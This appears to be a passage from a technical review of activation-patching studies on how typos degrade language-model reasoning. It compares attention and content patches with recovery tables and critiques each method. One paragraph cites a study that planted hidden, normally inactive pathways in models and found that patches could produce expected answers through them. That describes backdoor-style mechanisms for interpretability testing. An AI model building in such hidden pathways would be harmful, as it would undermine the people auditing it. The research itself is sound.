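Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the patch matters. Copying clean values into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether those values are enough to restore the right answer. Copying corrupted values into the clean run (noising) tests whether the model needs the clean values to get the answer right.

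Attention may have mattered even if restoring it alone doesn't fix the answers. Suppose a model can solve the problem about the house only if it attends to "150%" and also finds the correct number there. If a typo has damaged both, restoring only one (denoising) leaves the answer wrong, so each looks unimportant. Damaging either one when both are intact (noising) breaks the answer, which shows that both matter. If the model instead has two independent routes to the answer, restoring one is enough to correct the answer, but damaging one has no effect because the other still works.

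### Clean attention, clean content or both

Zhu and colleagues patched attention and content both separately and together. They gave each of their four open models 100 GSM8K questions with character swaps at r = 0.1 and proceeded as follows:

1. They matched each token of the corrupted question to a token of the clean one, using a standard program for comparing sequences. If "much" became "muhc" and split into two fragments, both fragments matched "much". The program found a genuine counterpart for 99.3% of positions and used a neighbouring token for the rest.
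2. They ran the model on the clean question and saved the attention logits from every head in every attention layer.
3. They ran it on the corrupted question with the clean logits in place of its own, lowering them where a word had split so that the fragments didn't gain attention just by being more numerous. They then applied the causal mask and the softmax as usual.
4. In a separate run, they replaced the embedding at each position with that of its clean counterpart, without inserting the clean logits.
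5. In a final run, they did both.

They report the results as recovery:

recovery = (A_patched − A_corrupted) / (A_clean − A_corrupted)

Here A is accuracy. A recovery of 100% means that the patch undid all the damage, and 0% means that it made no difference. A negative value means that the model answered fewer questions correctly with the patch than without it. The table gives the results with 95% intervals, which the researchers estimated by resampling the questions 2,000 times:

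| Model | Accuracy lost to typos (points) | Clean attention only | Clean content only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% (−88 to −8) | +56% (+24 to +88) | +71% (+41 to +103) |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% (−87 to +10) | +25% (−8 to +56) | +54% (+17 to +94) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% (−164 to −3) | −27% (−100 to +15) | +45% (+9 to +79) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% (−625 to −64) | +21% (−100 to +83) | −50% (−300 to +18) |

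Restoring clean attention alone lowered accuracy in all four models, and only Mistral's loss could easily be due to chance. Restoring clean content alone significantly raised accuracy only in Llama. Restoring both significantly raised accuracy in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. In every model, the combined effect was significantly better than the sum of the two separate effects.

The percentages make Qwen's results look more extreme than they are, because typos cost Qwen only 14 questions to begin with. Multiplying each recovery by the accuracy lost gives the number of questions gained or lost out of 100:

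| Model | Clean attention only | Clean content only | Both | Still missing with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −14 | +19 | +24 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | −6 | +6 | +13 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13 | −6 | +10 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −23 | +3 | −7 | 21 |

The effect of clean attention depends on the content. With corrupted content, clean attention reduced Llama's correct answers by 14. With clean content, it increased correct answers by 5 for Llama (24 instead of 19), 7 for Mistral and 16 for Gemma, but reduced them by 10 for Qwen. The increases are the best evidence in this experiment that attention matters, since they suggest that misplaced attention can cause some wrong answers even when the content is right.

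*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), which examines how models learn from examples in a prompt, uses a similar design. It averages each factor's effect with and without the other, which gives the factor's Shapley value. By that calculation, attention contributed (−14 + 5) / 2 = −4.5 questions in Llama, +0.5 in Mistral, +1.5 in Gemma and −16.5 in Qwen. Content contributed +28.5 in Llama, +12.5 in Mistral, +8.5 in Gemma and +9.5 in Qwen. By this measure, almost all the recovery came from restoring the content.

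### Does correct attention retrieve the wrong content?

Zhu and colleagues argue that clean attention does harm because it directs the model to the right places in the question when those places hold corrupted content. The model then retrieves the wrong information. They conclude that attention and content are coupled and that repairing one without the other can't work.

Research on correctly spelled arithmetic supports part of this. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, asked models short questions such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?" They replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at one token position with that layer's output for a question with different numbers, then measured how far the prediction moved towards the other question's answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, replacing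 outputs at the last token had large effects in attention layers 11 to 18 and in the feed-forward networks around layer 20.

They then chose pairs of questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the late feed-forward networks dropped sharply, while the effect of the attention layers barely changed. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that attention carries the numbers to the end of the question, where the feed-forward networks compute the result. They found the same pattern in three other models. Their main questions needed only one step and used whole numbers up to 300, each a single token, so solving GSM8K problems may involve more than this mechanism.

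If the model uses attention to retrieve numbers, a calculation can go wrong because the model attends to the wrong position or because the number at the correct position is wrong. Patching attention cannot recover a number that a typo has changed, but restoring the embeddings does, which probably accounts for some of the gain from clean content. Repeating the experiment without typos in the numbers would show how much of the gain this explains.

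Another experiment also found that the content heads retrieve can matter more than where they attend. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) patches the attention pattern of selected heads separately from the content they write to the residual stream. In one of its four settings, patching only the pattern scored 0.35 on its recovery measure, while patching only the content scored 0.88. Patching the content also did better in two other settings, but both patches had substantial effects in the fourth.

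Wrong content explains why clean attention fails to help, but not why accuracy falls below the unpatched run's. The unpatched model was already attending to the fragments, and the patch reduced that attention most of the way to the clean level. If attending to corrupted content caused the harm, this reduction should have helped a little.

A better explanation may be that the patch prevents the model from repairing misspelled words. In the clean run, "much" is one token, so there are no pieces to merge. An early head that merges words by attending one token back would attend from "much" to "how" in the phrase "how much". The patch imposes the same pattern on the last fragment of "muhc", so the head attends mostly to "how" instead of the first fragment, and the model may never put the word together. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models use attention to fragments to reconstruct the intended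 text.

The two explanations could be tested by inserting the clean logits only in the layers after the merging, or only at positions outside the misspelled words. This should remove most of the harm if the patch lowers accuracy by preventing repair, but the harm should remain if the model is retrieving wrong content.

### The damage from the patch itself

Restoring both attention and content should nearly recreate the clean run, since the model then has the clean embeddings and attention logits. But accuracy stayed 10 to 12 points below the clean level in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and 21 points below in Qwen. When Zhu and colleagues instead replaced the misspelled words' tokens with the originals, all four models returned to their clean accuracy. The patching procedure must therefore cause most of the shortfall.

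One likely reason is that the patched question keeps the length of the corrupted one. If "muhc" has two fragments, both get the embedding of "much", so the model in effect receives "how much much". The researchers lowered the attention logits to compensate, but the extra copy still occupies a position and passes through every layer. If several clean words correspond to fewer corrupted tokens, some of the clean words disappear. The procedure also matches only the tokens of the two questions, and the researchers don't mention attention from the model's answer tokens in their published protocol. If the patch stopped at the end of the question, it left out the steps where the model uses the numbers.

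The apparent harm from clean attention could come entirely from the patching procedure. Suppose that inserting clean attention in itself makes the model lose as many correct answers as it was still missing with both patches. Adding those answers back to the attention-only results gives −4 questions for Llama (−14 + 10), +5 for Mistral, −1 for Gemma and −2 for Qwen, all close to zero. This is a rough estimate, because the loss may differ between the two conditions. The attention-only condition doesn't duplicate any embeddings, but it does combine clean attention with corrupted content, which may cause other problems.

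Such combinations are a known weakness of patching. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patches often put a model in states that no ordinary input would produce. In a simple case, a model's natural states fill a circle of radius r centred at (0, 0), so (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 41% farther from the centre than the farthest natural state. Some of these unnatural states are harmless, but others activate parts of the network that play no role in normal use.

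The same problem can make a patch succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, and found that patches could produce the expected answer through these pathways. This may be rare in unmodified models, since at most 0.8% of successful patches in GPT-2 and Pythia models showed signs of relying on unusual activity. The greater risk for the attention experiment is that a patch fails because the combined state is unnatural, which would be weak evidence of how the model fails on an ordinary typo.

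In one of several checks before the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues patched the model on a question with no typos, and its output was identical to the unpatched model's. But without typos the two token sequences are the same length, so this check can't detect damage from mismatched lengths. A stronger control would split some words of a correctly spelled question into extra tokens, then insert the attention from the normally tokenized version. Any accuracy lost beyond what the splitting alone causes would measure the damage done by the patch.

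The content-only condition is also hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues describe it as clean embeddings under a corrupted attention pattern, but their protocol mentions saving logits only from the clean run. If the model instead computed its own attention from the restored embeddings, much of the clean attention would have been restored too. The main remaining error might then be that each duplicated word attracts attention twice. Clean logits correct for this, so the 5 to 16 more questions that three models got right with them may only reflect one part of the patch repairing damage from another. Gemma got 6 fewer questions right with the correct embeddings, which also suggests a problem with duplication or something like it, although the drop could be due to chance.

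Most of Qwen3.5-9B's layers have no attention logits to restore. A duplicated word enters the running memory of those layers twice, regardless of what the patch does in other layers. Qwen3.5-9B is also the only model that did worse with both patches than with neither, so its −164% is weak evidence about attention.

The reported recoveries cover one dataset, one kind of typo and one typo rate. The researchers also ran the experiment on BoolQ but don't report the recoveries, because typos lower accuracy there by only 4 to 10 points and dividing by such a small gap gives unstable percentages. Reporting the changes in accuracy would have avoided that problem. They also don't report the reverse patch, which inserts corrupted attention into a clean run.

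### Replacing a few embeddings

In an earlier and simpler test, Zhu and colleagues changed only the embeddings of unfamiliar tokens, meaning tokens in the corrupted question that did not occur within five positions of the same place in the clean one. They replaced each with the most similar clean embedding nearby if the cosine similarity was above 0.3, which changed about 3 of the roughly 75 tokens in a prompt. On 100 GSM8K questions with keyboard noise at r = 0.1, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 52%. Accuracy on the clean questions was 80%, so the replacements recovered 26% of the loss.

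The result fits the idea that damaged content causes errors, but 10 questions out of 100 is a small gain. It is statistically significant only if no more than about 26 answers in total changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The most similar embedding might not belong to the intended word, which may be one reason the gain wasn't larger.

Zhu and colleagues say that the test shows the effect of the fragments' embeddings independently of attention, but replacing an embedding also changes where the model attends. Better attention could therefore account for some of the 10 questions. Holding the attention weights fixed at their corrupted values while replacing the embeddings would separate the two effects.

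### Suppressing attention to unusual tokens

If fragments cause errors by drawing attention away from other words, reducing the attention on them should help. Zhu and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B on 200 examples. They first scored each token j by how far its hidden state h_j lies from the average hidden state h̄:

s_j = ‖h_j − h̄‖

They then multiplied every attention weight on that token by σ(−λs_j). The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ, which they set to 0.5 and 0.9, controls the strength of the suppression. Accuracy fell on all tasks, by up to 31 points on GSM8K, and they concluded that the model needs the attention it gives to fragments.

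However, the score identifies unusual hidden states, not misspelled words, and the most unusual one normally belongs to the first token, which serves as an attention sink. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's hidden states in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B are much longer than those of other tokens from layer 1 to layer 30. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain how such extreme values and attention sinks end up on the same few tokens in Llama and Qwen models. Misspelled words are less likely to stand out this way. The typos that David and colleagues studied, which left the number of tokens unchanged, changed the hidden state's direction but hardly changed its length.

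Unless Zhu and colleagues rescaled the distances first, which they don't mention, the formula removes nearly all attention to the first token, the sink, and also distorts attention to ordinary words. At large distances, σ(−λs) is almost equal to e^(−λs), so with λ = 0.5 a token at a distance of 30 keeps about 0.00003% of its weight. Distances that large are probably common in the upper layers. When Guo and colleagues tested layer 24, the longest hidden state apart from the first token's had a length between 29 and 38.

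Removing the attention sink can by itself make a model worse. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that fully removing sinks consistently lowered performance, whereas moderately weakening them improved it. Sun and colleagues found that language models don't generally need sinks, since other design choices can suppress them without hurting performance, but an already trained Llama model has learned to work with one.

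Zhu and colleagues report no results for suppression on clean prompts. If accuracy there also fell by about 31 points, the experiment would provide no evidence about typos. The researchers could also easily avoid using the outlier score, since they know which words they misspelled and could reduce attention to exactly those fragments, leaving the first token alone.

### Failures without misspelling

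Patching can also trace errors that follow from changes in wording that don't affect the correct answer. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed 677 GSM8K problems without misspelling anything. They renamed the characters in about half of the problems and reformatted numbers in the rest, such as writing "5 dollars" for "$5".

For each model, they took the first 60 flips and tried to undo them by copying hidden states from the original run into the changed one. They patched the positions where the two questions differed, one layer at a time. The results differed greatly between models of similar size:

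| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Failures recovered by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that failures pass through a narrow part of the network in Llama but spread across many layers in Mistral and Qwen. If so, restoring attention at a few positions might correct errors in one model and have no effect in another.

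The low recoveries are surprising, though. If two versions of a question have the same number of tokens, replacing the values at every changed position before the first layer restores the original question, so the model must give its original answer. A patch just after the first layer should work almost as well. The failure to recover any of Qwen's original answers may mean that token positions were misaligned between the two runs. The published formula uses the same position number in both, but "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens, which shifts every token after them.

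Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, a study of misleading comments and names in computer code. They wrote 45 sets of short programs in which no change altered the number of tokens for any of their four models. A typo study could do the same, but only with typos that don't split words into more tokens, so it would miss the effects of that splitting.

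The flip rates also seem high. A flip requires a correct answer to the original problem, so Mistral must have solved the original versions of at least 63.1% of the problems whose numbers were rewritten. Zhu and colleagues measured 39.7% accuracy on clean GSM8K questions with a later version of the same model. Different prompts and questions could account for some of the gap.

Hidden-state patching also can't separate attention from content, because a clean hidden state supplies clean keys and values to every later layer. Han and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they set the output of one attention layer or one feed-forward network to zero. In Mistral, removing an attention layer corrected 27 of the 60 failures, and removing a feed-forward network corrected 21. In Qwen, the counts were 24 and 29. In Llama, either removal corrected many failures, and removing a feed-forward network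 corrected 46 of 60. Han and colleagues conclude that attention contributes more to failures in Mistral and Llama, and feed-forward networks contribute more in Qwen.

These differences are small for samples of 60. The test is also lenient, because it counts a failure as corrected if removing any single layer yields the right answer, which gives a 32-layer model 32 chances. Removing an attention layer corrected nine times as many of Mistral's failures as copying in the correct hidden states did, so some of these corrections may be chance changes to borderline answers. Counting how many right answers the same removals turn wrong would help test this.

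The predictions for the original and changed questions also began to differ earlier when the answer flipped, at layer 9.1 on average in Mistral compared with 11.6 when it didn't. Han and colleagues used their findings to choose which layers to repair. Adding a fixed correction to the hidden states repaired 12.2% of the failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Retraining selected layers did about as well. These rates follow the order Han and colleagues predicted, but they are low enough that ordinary variation between runs, which Hu and colleagues put at 7.5% of answers, could account for some of the repairs.

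### Spell-checkers and other repairs

Practical repairs offer indirect evidence about the cause of the errors. Zhu and colleagues tested three of them on Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 questions per condition and r = 0.1. One was a spell-checker, one was a prompt warning the model about noise in the text, and one was self-repair, in which the model rewrites the question before answering it. The table gives the changes in accuracy in points, calculated from their recoveries:

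| | BoolQ, keyboard noise | BoolQ, character swap | GSM8K, keyboard noise | GSM8K, character swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to typos | −10 | −10 | −16 | −14 |
| Change with spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Change with warning | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Change with self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the spell-checker's 30% recovery on BoolQ as the only clearly positive result, but it amounts to three questions. With keyboard noise, self-repair lowered BoolQ accuracy to 13%. They say this happened because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Guessing yes or no would give about 50%, so many of the model's replies probably contained no usable answer.

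A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did better as an editor in one condition. When it rewrote the questions, accuracy on BoolQ with keyboard noise rose from 72% to 80%, about the same as on clean questions. Accuracy didn't change in the other three conditions. Typos had lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 20 points, and the rewriting recovered none of that loss.

Rescaling attention didn't help either. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues moved attention away from tokens with unusual hidden states but left the text unchanged. Accuracy fell from 64% to 61% on BoolQ with keyboard noise, from 83% to 82% with swaps, and from 22% to 18% on HellaSwag with keyboard noise. All three changes could be due to chance. The method again selects tokens by their hidden states, so it may also have moved attention away from the attention sink.

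Zhu and colleagues argue that these repairs fail because each acts on attention or content alone. That may be true of rescaling, but it can't be true of a spell-checker that finds the right word, because the corrected word has its original tokens and the model computes both attention and content from them. Supplying the clean tokens also recreates the clean prompt, so accuracy has to return whether attention or content caused the errors. The full recovery therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

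The more likely problem is that spell-checking often chooses the wrong word. Zhu and colleagues also built a repair tool that works from the corrupted text alone. It flags words that are rare, surprising or split into unusually many pieces, then replaces them with similar words from a vocabulary. Detection worked fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.81, but the tool restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time and had a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%. Across four models and two datasets, the tool never raised accuracy significantly and once lowered it significantly.

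At those rates, most questions still contain errors after correction. If a question has five misspelled words and the tool restores each with a probability of 0.7, it restores all five only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Otherwise, at least one word stays misspelled or is replaced by a wrong but correctly spelled word, which gives the model less evidence of an error.
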